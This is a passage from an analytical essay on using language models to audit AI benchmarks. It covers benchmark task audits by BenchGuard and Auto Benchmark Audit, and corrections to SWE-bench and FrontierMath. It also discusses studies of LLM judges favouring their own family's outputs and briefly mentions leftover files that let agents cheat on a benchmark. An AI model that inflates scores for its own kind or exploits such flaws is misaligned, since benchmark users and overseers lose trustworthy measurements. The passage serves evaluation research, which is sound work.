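The same uncertainty affects their finding about tone. They report that models "often learn biases from authors' tone" and give inflated scores when it is positive, but "authors" could mean the benchmark's developers or whoever wrote the explanations. They also don't measure the size of the effect. A simple test would be to give a model two versions of a paper with the same facts but different tones. "In an exhaustive validation effort, two authors checked 50 answers" should get the same score as "two authors checked 50 answers". Developers have an obvious incentive to use the first wording, so a text reviewer should pass this test before anyone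 relies on it.

One of MEQA's sub-criteria covers benchmarks that use a model as a grader. A benchmark gets a high score only if its developers regularly compare the model's scores with experts' scores and calculate how often they agree. MEQA's test of GPT-4o would not meet that standard.

### Were the experts wrong 26% of the time?

Winata and colleagues ran their model on whole papers, so their comparison with people includes finding the evidence. They took 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks between 2022 and 2024, some accepted and some rejected. One expert labelled each paper, and a second checked and corrected the labels. Winata and colleagues then re-annotated 100 data points using the output of GPT-4.1 mini, and judged 26% of the corrected human annotations to be wrong. They conclude that people often overlook fine details and that help from a model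 could reduce such errors.

With only 100 data points, chance alone means the true share of wrong labels could plausibly be from roughly 18% to 35%. The bigger problem is that the re-annotator could see the model's answers. Suppose the model disagreed with the human label on 40 of the 100 points. Perhaps 26 of those human labels were wrong, and the re-annotator corrected exactly those. Or perhaps only 12 were wrong, and the re-annotator corrected them but also sided with the model on half of the other 28, where the human label was right. Both cases give 26 changed labels, so we can't tell from the published figure which one happened.

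This interpretation has some merit. The model had to cite where in the benchmark's paper it found its evidence, so a person could check it. If an appendix names the people who checked the data and the first expert missed it, the human label was wrong no matter who pointed it out. Being able to check the evidence protects less well against deference to the model when a label depends on how one reads a definition. In many of the errors, annotators had classified annotations by people as the work of a model, which could depend on such a reading. Winata and colleagues saw similar mistakes in the model's output.

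That last observation means the 26% could also be too low. If the expert and the model both misread a paper in the same way, nothing prompts the person re-annotating it to look again. The second expert's original check had a similar weakness, because that expert saw the first expert's labels and may have accepted some too readily.

A better design would show a fresh expert the human label and the model's label in random order, each with its supporting passage, without saying which was which. The sample should include cases where the two agree. To measure deference directly, researchers could also add deliberately wrong labels, attribute them to the model, and count how many the experts accept. Even if all 26 corrections were right, they would measure the human annotators' error rate, not the model's accuracy.

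### Checklists for medical reviews

A study from medicine, *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (Kataoka, So and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem. It tested models on systematic reviews, which are papers that collect and assess all the studies on a question. PRISMA 2020 is a checklist of what these reviews should report, with 41 items for the main text and 12 for the abstract. For earlier studies, two investigators had independently decided whether each review reported each item and then settled their disagreements. The models couldn't have influenced these decisions because Kataoka and colleagues ran them later.

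The task resembles the easier parts of BetterBench, since the model reads a paper and decides whether it reports something. Kataoka and colleagues gave each model the whole checklist in one prompt and asked for a "yes" or "no" with a short reason for each item. On ten reviews in emergency medicine, ten models averaged about 79% accuracy with the checklist and 45% without it. Accuracy did not differ significantly between a plain-text checklist and three structured formats. For a text review, this suggests including the full wording of each criterion in the prompt, even if the model has probably seen the rubric before, and not worrying much about the format.

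The models also made different kinds of errors. GPT-4o, the least accurate of the ten at 70.6%, correctly identified 97.3% of the items that the experts considered reported (its sensitivity) but only 33.9% of those they considered missing (its specificity). GPT-5 was much stricter, with a sensitivity of 77.2% and a specificity of 85.7%. A lenient model would make a benchmark paper look better documented than it is, while a strict one would lead reviewers to search for information the paper already reports.

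Some models also give benchmark tasks higher ratings than others do. In *SPM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on a type of microscopy, four models rated the same 200 questions for quality. GPT-5.5 gave an average of 3.86 out of 5 and Qwen 3.6 Max gave 4.71. Scores from different reviewers therefore need some adjustment before they can go into the same ranking.

Kataoka and colleagues looked at individual items by running Qwen3-Max, another lenient model, on 120 reviews in rehabilitation medicine. Its overall accuracy was 78.2%, with a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 49.3%. Some of its errors were systematic:

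| Checklist item | Experts' answer | Number of reviews | Model disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for presenting results in tables or figures | Not reported | 92 | 92 |
| Variables other than outcomes | Not reported | 75 | 75 |
| Outcomes for which data were collected | Not reported | 68 | 68 |
| Changes to the registered plan | Reported | 58 | 50 |
| Availability of data | Reported | 91 | 55 |
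| Search strategy | Reported | 62 | 33 |

On the first three items, the model never detected that something was missing, possibly because the reviews contained material on the right subject. A paper full of tables may seem to explain how its authors made them. The same could easily happen with benchmarks. If a paper reports a human score of 94%, a lenient model might give BetterBench's full 15 points for human performance, even though the rule also requires the developers to explain how they obtained the figure.

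The last three items show the opposite error, where the experts found information that the model missed. This may be because papers often put such details in an appendix or a closing statement. Benchmark papers do the same with licences and contact details, so a model's "not found" is worth checking even on simple items.

Judging from the reported figures, about 63% of the experts' answers were "yes". A program that always answered "yes" would be right about 63% of the time, and Qwen3-Max improved on that by about 15 percentage points. Its Cohen's kappa works out at roughly 0.49. Kataoka and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the results before an editor acts on them.

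### How leniency compresses scores

Errors of this kind don't average out when a program adds up the items. If a paper truly meets a share p of the criteria, the share that the model reports will on average be

reported share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If Qwen3-Max made the same errors on a benchmark rubric with 20 yes/no criteria, a benchmark that met 10 of them would get credit for about 14.6, and one that met 16 would get credit for about 17.2. Both scores are too high, and the real difference of six criteria shrinks to less than three. The errors multiply any real difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.44 here and would be 0.63 for GPT-5. The weaker benchmark gains more because it has more unmet criteria that the model can wrongly mark as met.

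If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned around to estimate the true share:

p = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This might work for the average of many papers, but not for a single criterion for which the model always outputs "yes", because that output carries no information. The error rates would also have to be measured on benchmark papers with the same model and rubric, which none of these studies has done. Kataoka and colleagues' figures only show how large the distortion could be.

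### Testing each claim against the sources

*Auto-Benchmark Card* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that describes a benchmark without scoring it, then checks whether the sources support every statement in the description. The result is a BenchmarkCard, a standard form with fields such as the benchmark's purpose, methodology and limitations.

The user names a benchmark, and the system looks it up in Unitxt, a catalogue of evaluation datasets. The system then follows the links to the benchmark's paper and to its page on Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. A language model fills in the card, and a separate tool adds potential risks from a fixed list.

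To check the card, a language model splits it into atomic statements, each small enough to be right or wrong by itself. "The benchmark has 1,000 arithmetic tasks with answers that two authors checked" would become at least three statements: the benchmark has 1,000 tasks, the tasks are arithmetic, and two authors checked the answers. For each statement, the system searches the collected documents by keyword and by meaning, and a model ranks the results. A program called FactReasoner then compares the statement with the best passages and gives it a score near 1 if they support it, near 0 if they contradict it, and around 0.5 if they do neither. Statements with low scores go back to a model for rewriting or to a person.

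This addresses a weakness of DataRubrics, in which the model gives a reason and a location but nothing checks whether the passage supports the label. The same procedure could test a reviewer's reasons before anyone saw its scores. It would probably catch an invented fact, and it might also reduce the effect of tone, because the program can confirm little about a phrase like "exhaustive validation" beyond how many answers somebody checked.

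Hofmann and colleagues don't report how accurate the cards are or how many errors the check catches, but they do explain one of the check's limits. Suppose a source says that a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish, with some questions that also address Portuguese. A card that lists only Portuguese would pass, because the source mentions Portuguese. A model reviewer could mislead in the same way by quoting only the criterion on which the developers did careful work. A fixed rubric helps because the model has to answer every question.

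The check also depends on the developers' own account. If their paper falsely says that experts verified every answer, the claim will score near 1. The check is also of little use for negative findings because, as with BetterBench's zeros, there is nothing to quote. If a reviewer writes that the developers never measured human performance, the score will usually be around 0.5.

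## Checking the tasks, answer keys and grading code

Developers can describe a benchmark accurately in their paper and still release one that is broken. ScienceAgentBench consists of 102 data-analysis tasks from fields such as geoscience and computational biology. Its creators and nine subject experts reviewed the tasks in several rounds, and a review of the paper's text would rightly give them credit for that. One task asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that encodes a molecule's structure as a string of letters and symbols. But the grading code searches the response for the drug name "Foscarnet", so an AI system that follows the instructions fails. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers missed this defect in every round.

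The instructions and the grading code each look reasonable on their own, so the problem appears only when someone reads them together. Tu and colleagues suspect that developers miss such mismatches because their own choices seem obvious to them once they have written a solution, and they forget to state them.

A task audit compares four parts of a task: the instructions, the environment, the reference solution (the program or answer that the developers consider correct) and the grader. Reading them does not always reveal a fault. For example, one task in Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line work, relies on an online protein database. The developers' own solution stopped working after the database changed, according to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026). The simplest way to catch this kind of fault is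 to run the reference solution through the grader. A failure means that something is broken. The grader may still reject other correct solutions even if it accepts this one, so it helps to run several different ones.

### Precision and recall

An auditor can flag a sound task or miss a defective one. Suppose that 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are defective, and that an auditor catches 80 of them but also flags 40 of the sound ones:

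| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 120 | 380 | 500 |

Precision is the share of flagged tasks that are defective, here 80/120, or 67%. Recall is the share of defective tasks that the auditor flagged, here 80/100, or 80%.

Precision is easier to measure, because an expert only has to read the 120 flagged tasks. Recall also depends on the 20 defects the auditor missed. To estimate recall, researchers can compare the flags with a list of defects somebody else compiled, or check a random sample of the unflagged tasks. In this example, a sample of 100 unflagged tasks would contain about five defects.

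Precision also depends on how common defects are. If only 10 of the 500 tasks were defective and the auditor's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 49 sound tasks, so precision would drop to 14%. Precision measured on a carelessly built benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the share of flags that will be false alarms on a carefully built one.

### How BenchGuard compares the files

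BenchGuard, the system that Tu and colleagues released in April 2026, does most of its work in a single request to a language model. The prompt contains the instructions, the reference program and the grading script, with line numbers, along with information about the input data and the environment. The model then works through six steps:

1. Work out what output the task asks for.
2. Trace the reference program and compare it with the instructions.
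3. Trace the grading script and check that it tests what the instructions request.
4. Look for information missing from the instructions.
5. Look for problems in the environment, such as wrong file paths.
6. Merge duplicates and write the final list of findings.

In the fourth step, the model has to distinguish details an agent could find by opening the files, such as a column name, from choices it could only guess, such as a statistical threshold. Only the second kind counts as a defect. In the sixth step, two findings are merged if a single repair would fix both. Each finding includes the relevant lines of code, a suggested repair, a severity and a confidence between 0 and 1. BenchGuard drops findings with a confidence below 0.3, but these confidence scores are not calibrated, so a score of 0.8 does not mean the finding has an 80% chance of being right.

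BenchGuard uses a model alongside an ordinary program that runs some fixed checks. In its basic mode, it doesn't run the task, but it can also examine a program that an agent wrote for the task and the grader's log. These can reveal, for example, that the grader rejects a correct list because its items are in a different order.

BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors confirmed. In one task, the instructions specify one heart-signal file, but the reference solution reads a different one. Claude Opus 4.6 on its own found 10 of the 12 defects from the task files, and 11 when it also had an agent's programs. Because the 12 defects came from BenchGuard's own audit, these figures only show how much of the models' combined result a single model can reproduce. They don't measure recall, since a defect that every model missed would not be on the list.

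BIXBench, a set of 205 bioinformatics tasks, provides a better test. Experts had re-reviewed 50 of the tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 separate issues. (Phylo, the company that published the 50 tasks, is also an affiliation of several of BenchGuard's authors, but they report that the experts' revisions were independent of BenchGuard.) Five models audited the same tasks:

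| Who had to find the issue | Exact matches out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Any of the five models | 20 |
| At least two of the five | 15 |
| At least three of the five | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model | 13 |

The often-quoted 83.3% is in the first row, but anyone who uses one model should expect something closer to the 54.2% in the last row. The number also depends on which model judges whether two descriptions refer to the same problem. A Gemini model was the judge for the main result, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked its exact matches by hand. The total was 19 with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the 24 issues, 21 concerned missing or ambiguous information in the instructions and none concerned the grading code, so the test doesn't measure how often BenchGuard would catch something like the drug-name problem.

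Pooling five models also produces a lot to read. They returned 383 findings for the 50 tasks, including repeats, and 272 of those didn't match any expert issue, even partly. Tu and colleagues judged 24 of the 272 to be strong possible contradictions, which described five separate problems. In one, the reference solution silently drops two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models reported this problem, which the experts had not recorded. Most of the other unmatched findings were generic complaints about grading, disputes over defensible scientific choices, or requests for details that didn't affect the score.

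BenchGuard's precision on BIXBench remains uncertain. Tu and colleagues report how often its findings agree with the experts' revisions, but they explicitly avoid calling this precision because the experts missed things too. False alarms may not matter much at this scale, since sorting through the unmatched findings took less than an hour. The five-model audit itself took less than 12 minutes and cost $14.38.

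### Auto Benchmark Audit on 168 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues' system, Auto Benchmark Audit, followed in May 2026 and covers far more benchmarks. One agent downloads a benchmark and writes a program that records where each task's instructions, reference answer and grader are. Another agent, Claude Opus 4.7 with command-line tools, then audits each task in a fresh session. It has to imagine giving the prompt to five competent developers who can't see the tests. If most of them could produce a passing solution, the task is fine, however difficult it is. A minor issue is a gap that a competent developer could fill with some effort. A major issue is a gap that no amount of expertise could resolve, or a grader that tests the wrong thing.

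In the system's static mode, the auditor receives only the task. In trajectory mode, it also receives the record of an agent's attempt and the test results. The largest audit used static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, usually a sample of up to 200 or 500 tasks from each. It found major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major issues ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. In a small sample, static audits cost an average of roughly $0.60 per task, which would put the cost of auditing all 34,285 tasks at about $20,000.

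One of the major issues is in MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images with questions from many subjects. One question shows a painting and asks whether it was made for a royal palace, a religious institution, a private home or a civic building. The answer key has "royal palace", but the auditor recognised the painting as the *Annunciation* that Fra Angelico made for the convent of San Marco in Florence. A human reviewer agreed that the key was wrong. A model that correctly answers "a religious institution" therefore loses the point.

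In the drug-name defect, two files contradict each other, but nothing in the MMMU-Pro files contradicts "royal palace", so the auditor had to come up with the correct answer itself. A model that made the same mistake as the key would have passed the task. This problem is discussed in the section on circularity.

Reviewers checked the system's precision by reading 56 of its major findings, from 12 well-known benchmarks. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. Sampling error alone means the true rate of full agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 83%. For 30 minor findings, reviewers fully agreed with 63% and at least partly agreed with 83%. None of the 12 benchmarks was medical or mainly about safety, although those two areas accounted for more than a third of the tasks with major issues.

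Some of the totals in those unchecked areas look odd. The auditor found major issues in 115 of 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench, 195 of 200 in ClinBench and 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards. The last of these is apparently the form for describing benchmarks that Hofmann and colleagues' system fills in, not a benchmark in the usual sense. A single missing file or a misunderstanding by the first agent could produce results like these. Leaving out BenchmarkCards would barely change the 25.7% average, but it would be worth reading a few findings from every benchmark with a rate near 100% before quoting that figure.

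Even a detailed finding can be hard to verify. In one task in Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, the agent must find sources on various AI models and prioritize official ones. According to the auditor, the only source that the grader accepts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a copy in someone's personal account. The auditor cited the exact lines, but the human reviewer disagreed. Wang and colleagues don't give the reviewer's reasons, so readers can't tell whether the auditor or the reviewer was right.

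Wang and colleagues tested recall on only three benchmarks. The strongest test used 21 issues they extracted from repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 proposed without having seen the audit. In trajectory mode, the auditor fully matched 14 of these (66.7%) and partly matched another three. One issue it missed was a set of leftover installation files that let agents cheat. Such defects inflate scores, and a reviewer who mainly checks whether a good solution could fail can easily overlook them. On the BenchGuard issues for BIXBench, the auditor matched 15 of 24 with Claude Opus 4.6, while BenchGuard matched 13 with the same model. On ScienceAgentBench, both found 10 of 12.

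Of those three, only Terminal-Bench 2 is among the 168 benchmarks, so the other 167 have no recall figure. Across the benchmarks it audited in both modes, the system rated only about half of the major issues from trajectory mode as major in static mode. Since the large audit used static mode, it probably missed many defects that show up only when an agent attempts the task.

### What removing or repairing tasks does to scores

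SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problem reports from open-source Python projects. A model has to write a fix for each one without seeing the tests used to grade the fix. When Wang and colleagues removed every task that trajectory mode flagged, the average score on the public leaderboard rose by 9.9% for this benchmark and 9.6% for Terminal-Bench 2 (apparently percentage points, the unit in their charts). The best system's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 90.8%. The top three systems kept their order, but one other system rose eight places and another fell eight.

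Much of the increase comes from removing tasks with only minor issues, which a competent developer can by definition work around. Removing only the tasks with major issues raises the best system's score to 84.1%, a gain of 4.9 points instead of 11.6.

Removing tasks at random would leave the average roughly unchanged, so the increase shows that systems fail the flagged tasks more often than the others. It doesn't prove that those tasks are defective, because the auditor may have mistaken hard tasks for broken ones. In trajectory mode, the auditor can also see whether the agent failed, which could influence its judgment. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the auditor also flagged a fair number of tasks that the agent had passed, so it wasn't flagging tasks only because the agent had failed them. The hand review provides stronger evidence, as reviewers fully agreed with 92%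 of 25 major findings that trajectory mode made on SWE-bench Verified.

Repairing flawed tasks shows their effect on scores more clearly than removing them, because the hard tasks stay in the benchmark. The ScienceAgentBench team released a corrected version after checking issues that BenchGuard had flagged. Tu and colleagues report that the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 6.5% to 8.2%, and that of the larger Qwen3-32B from 14.7% to 15.0%. On another measure, the score of a further-trained version of Qwen3-8B fell from 43.1% to 41.2%, because its original score had been too high. These changes are much smaller than the ones from removing tasks, though they come from a different benchmark and weaker models.

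### The large corrections of 2026

People had already cleaned up SWE-bench once. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, August 2024) presented these 500 problems as a human-validated subset that measures coding ability more reliably.

OpenAI published the second audit in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six human engineers then reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found serious problems in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the instructions don't mention, so a correct fix with a different function name fails.

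Models carried out most of a separate check for contamination, which means that a model has seen the test material during training. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task to get three other models to produce memorized material, and a judge model rated how much of it each response contained. People reviewed the strongest examples that OpenAI published.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Looking at failures is a good way to find tests that are too strict but a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, since models pass those.

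OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too. This time, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, models did much more of the work. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and attempted solutions for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed:

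- Agents inspected the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts, several times for each task. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken.
- Five engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own judgement before they could use the automated analysis. They classed 249 tasks as broken.

OpenAI adds that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. This probably refers to the 200 tasks that the agent review flagged. If so, the engineers confirmed that all 200 were broken, and the agent review had a precision of 100% and a recall of 80% (200 of 249) among the tasks that the filter flagged.

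The comparison behind these figures favours the agents. A researcher made the final decisions in the agent review, and the engineers could read the automated analysis before choosing a label. More importantly, the 445 tasks that the filter passed received no deeper review, so nobody knows how many defects it missed. The engineers also chose tests that check too little as the main problem more often, for 9.4% of the benchmark compared with 4.1% in the agent review. An agent that mainly studies failed attempts may be less likely to notice that a wrong solution would pass.

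OpenAI's results also allow a rough check on Auto Benchmark Audit. In static mode, that system found major issues in 21 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 85 in SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI listed 82 and 249 tasks with serious defects in these benchmarks, so static mode caught at most 26% and 34% of them. Counting tasks with minor issues raises these maximums to 70% and 91%. The two reviews define a serious defect somewhat differently, but the comparison suggests that static mode greatly undercounts serious defects in coding benchmarks, even if it overcounts them elsewhere.

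The third correction concerns FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. At its release, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, according to Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but wanted people to review them thoroughly before it released new scores. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. A secondary account on systems-analysis.ru reports that 135 of the original 350 problems were corrected and 12 were removed.

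Models therefore contributed the first flags, and people had to confirm them. The two percentages don't measure the precision or recall of the models' flags. Some of the early flags may have been wrong, and the later review may have found errors that the first pass missed or counted less serious ones. Still, a change in definition alone is unlikely to explain the jump from 7% to 42%. Experts had vetted these problems from the start, and the AI-assisted review led to a correction several times larger than their estimate.

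### When every task is sound

None of these audits checks whether the tasks measure the right ability. Auto Benchmark Audit checks whether a competent person could tell from the prompt what a passing answer looks like. A spelling test with clear instructions and a correct answer key would pass, even if its paper described it as a test of scientific reasoning.

Contamination causes a similar problem. OpenAI found that Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of one SWE-bench Verified task, reproduced details of the problem description and the official fix, including exact line numbers. Even if the instructions, environment and tests for such a task are flawless, a model might answer correctly because it remembers the fix rather than because it can program.

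## Self-preference: does a model favour benchmarks made by its own kind?

Developers use language models to write benchmark tasks and answer keys, so a model reviewer may belong to the same family as the model that wrote the material it reviews. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own or its family's work higher than equally good work by others. If a Qwen model wrote better arithmetic tasks than a Gemma model, a Qwen reviewer would be right to rate them higher, as a fair expert would, so the higher rating alone would not show self-preference.

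In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models judge news summaries. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it favoured them. But Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that early tests of this kind did not separate favouritism from quality, so a model could have preferred its own summaries to a weaker model's because they were better.

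### The SPM-Bench ratings

Ratings of benchmarks can be misread in the same way. The researchers behind *SPM-Bench*, the microscopy benchmark mentioned earlier, work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. However, a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the 2,703 questions, using figures and captions from published papers. Another model, which the paper calls only the "Advisory Model", assessed each question and answer on six criteria and sent them back for improvement. Four models then rated the same 200 questions from 1 to 5:

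| Rater | Developer | Overall quality | Correctness of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 3.84 | 4.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 4.05 | 4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 4.18 | 4.72 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | Alibaba | 4.74 | 4.81 |

Qwen gave the questions the highest ratings, and it comes from the company that built the benchmark, which looks suspicious. But a Gemini model wrote the questions, so if models favour text by their own family, Gemini should rate them generously. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated them 0.56 points lower than Qwen did.

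That doesn't rule out self-preference in Gemini either. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be a strict judge that would have given 3.9 to equally good questions by another family, and Qwen 3.6 Max may rate all questions generously. Differences between judges can reflect both general leniency and favouritism. To separate the two, the same four models would have to rate questions written by other families.

The paper reports no human ratings, so it is also unclear whether 3.84 or 4.74 is more accurate. It still treats the AI ratings as strong evidence of near-expert quality and gives their average as 4.08. That doesn't match its table, where overall quality averages 4.20 and all five rated qualities together average about 4.3.

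### A crossed test

In a crossed test, judges from two families both rate benchmarks made by both families. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Benchmarks made by A | Benchmarks made by B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Judge B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Let d be the true difference in quality between the A-made and B-made benchmarks, and let f_A and f_B be the extra points that each judge gives its own family. A judge's general leniency raises both of its ratings equally, so it drops out of the differences:

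judge A's difference = d + f_A = 0.4

judge B's difference = d − f_B = 0.0

Subtracting the second line from the first removes d as well:

(4.2 − 3.8) − (4.0 − 4.0) = f_A + f_B = 0.4

The two judges' self-preference therefore adds up to 0.4 points, but the ratings alone don't show how much comes from each. If the benchmarks are equally good, all of it comes from judge A. If the A-made benchmarks really are 0.4 points better, judge A is fair, and judge B overrates its own family's benchmarks by enough to cancel the difference.

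Expert ratings can settle this. Suppose experts who don't know which model made which benchmark rate the A-made ones 0.1 points higher. Then d = 0.1, f_A = 0.3 and f_B = 0.1. The experts can be stricter than the models overall, because the calculation uses only the difference between their ratings of A-made and B-made benchmarks. But they have to use the scale in a similar way to the models, so that a gap of 0.1 represents the same difference in quality in both sets of ratings.

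This test needs many benchmarks. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 and there are 20 benchmarks per family, the contrast has a standard error of about 0.22, so a contrast of 0.4 could still be due to chance. With 100 benchmarks per family, the standard error falls to 0.10.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, ran a crossed test on chat answers. Four open model families answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared the answers two at a time, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own answers, only those of a relative. The table shows the average share of support that each family's answers received, with a tie counting as half a win:

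| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |

The differences come from unrounded figures. All four are statistically significant. In the crossed comparison, the two judges favour their own families equally. A simpler method, comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, would put Qwen's bias at 16.0 points and Yi's at −0.4, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

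Awuni and colleagues also added human verdicts to the analysis as an independent measure of quality, and the effect didn't shrink. The two human labellers agreed on only 66.5% of the pairs, so small differences in quality could have gone unnoticed. Reversing the order of the answers also changed the judges' verdicts in 55.4% of cases. The researchers counted those cases as ties, which removes the effect of order but may also hide some favouritism.

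### Favouring its own mistakes

Tasks with known answers allow a more direct test. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger models prefer their own answers more, but that much of this preference is justified because their answers are better. Harmful self-preference, in which a judge picks its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on tasks that the judge did badly.

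Even that may not be favouritism, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to recognise a wrong answer, whichever model wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much the judge's support changed. On a reading test, a small Qwen 2.5 model gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30.0% of being the better choice. It gave other models' wrong answers 6.5 points more, so it showed no self-preference. On a set of open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers 43.5%, 22.9 points more than it gave comparable answers by other models.

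They repeated the experiments of four earlier studies in this way, using 16 models and 9 datasets. One of the four was the study by Panickssery and colleagues. On average, the judges' general uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method would have measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some self-preference remained, but much less than early studies suggested.

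The same mistake would be easy to make with benchmarks. If a model approves 30% of the wrong answer keys that its own family wrote, that is a reason to distrust it as a reviewer. The result is evidence of self-preference only if the model approves a smaller share of the wrong keys that other families wrote, at similar difficulty.

### Yes/no criteria

A text review usually asks whether a paper meets a criterion. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on questions of this form. They counted how often a judge wrongly marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If a judge wrongly passes 12% of the criteria its own answers fail and 10% of those that answers from unrelated families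 fail, the ratio is 1.2.

The researchers used three benchmarks. IFEval has instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". In LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, each criterion is a test that the code should pass. HealthBench has criteria written by people for medical chat answers. These have no certain answers, so the researchers used a majority vote of five models as the reference.

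| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

No judge has the same bias on every benchmark. On HealthBench, Llama 4 Maverick was clearly stricter with its own answers than with other models' answers. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.48 to 2.53, so the result may be due to chance.

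GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench implies that it wrongly passed at most about 5% of the tests that unrelated models' code failed, since no rate can exceed 100%. It is an excellent judge of other models' code but much worse at judging its own. Favouritism could explain this gap. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-5 misreads a task when writing the code and misreads it again when judging the code. The next section discusses such shared errors.

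On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. It affected criteria about communication and emergency referrals more than those about accuracy. If the same is true of rubrics for reviewing benchmarks, the reviewer's model family would matter little for "does it have a licence?" and more for "is the account of the annotation comprehensive?". Pombal and colleagues did not test this.

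They also found that, on IFEval, asking a model to choose the better of two answers produced much more self-preference than asking it to score one answer at a time. This is a reason to have a model score each benchmark separately. Asking about one criterion per request produced slightly more self-preference than asking about all of them together, which is a reason against using a separate request for each criterion, though doing so may have other advantages.

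Asking the judge to reason first doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference. But Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this after controlling for uncertainty, and Pombal and colleagues found no reduction from greater reasoning effort on IFEval.

### Recognition, familiarity and labels

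If better quality doesn't explain all of the preference, a judge might favour its own text because it recognises it, as Panickssery and colleagues suggested. It might also favour any text that resembles what it would have written, without identifying the author.

Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity by the probability each judge assigned to each word fragment in an answer. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability to fragments from their own family's answers as to those from other families'. When the researchers added this measure to their statistical model, the same-family effect fell by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, since predictable text may also be better. They also used only the first 400 characters of each answer. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compared judges' verdicts with those of three outside models,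 reports that an answer's style and the data used in the later stages of a judge's training also affect self-preference.

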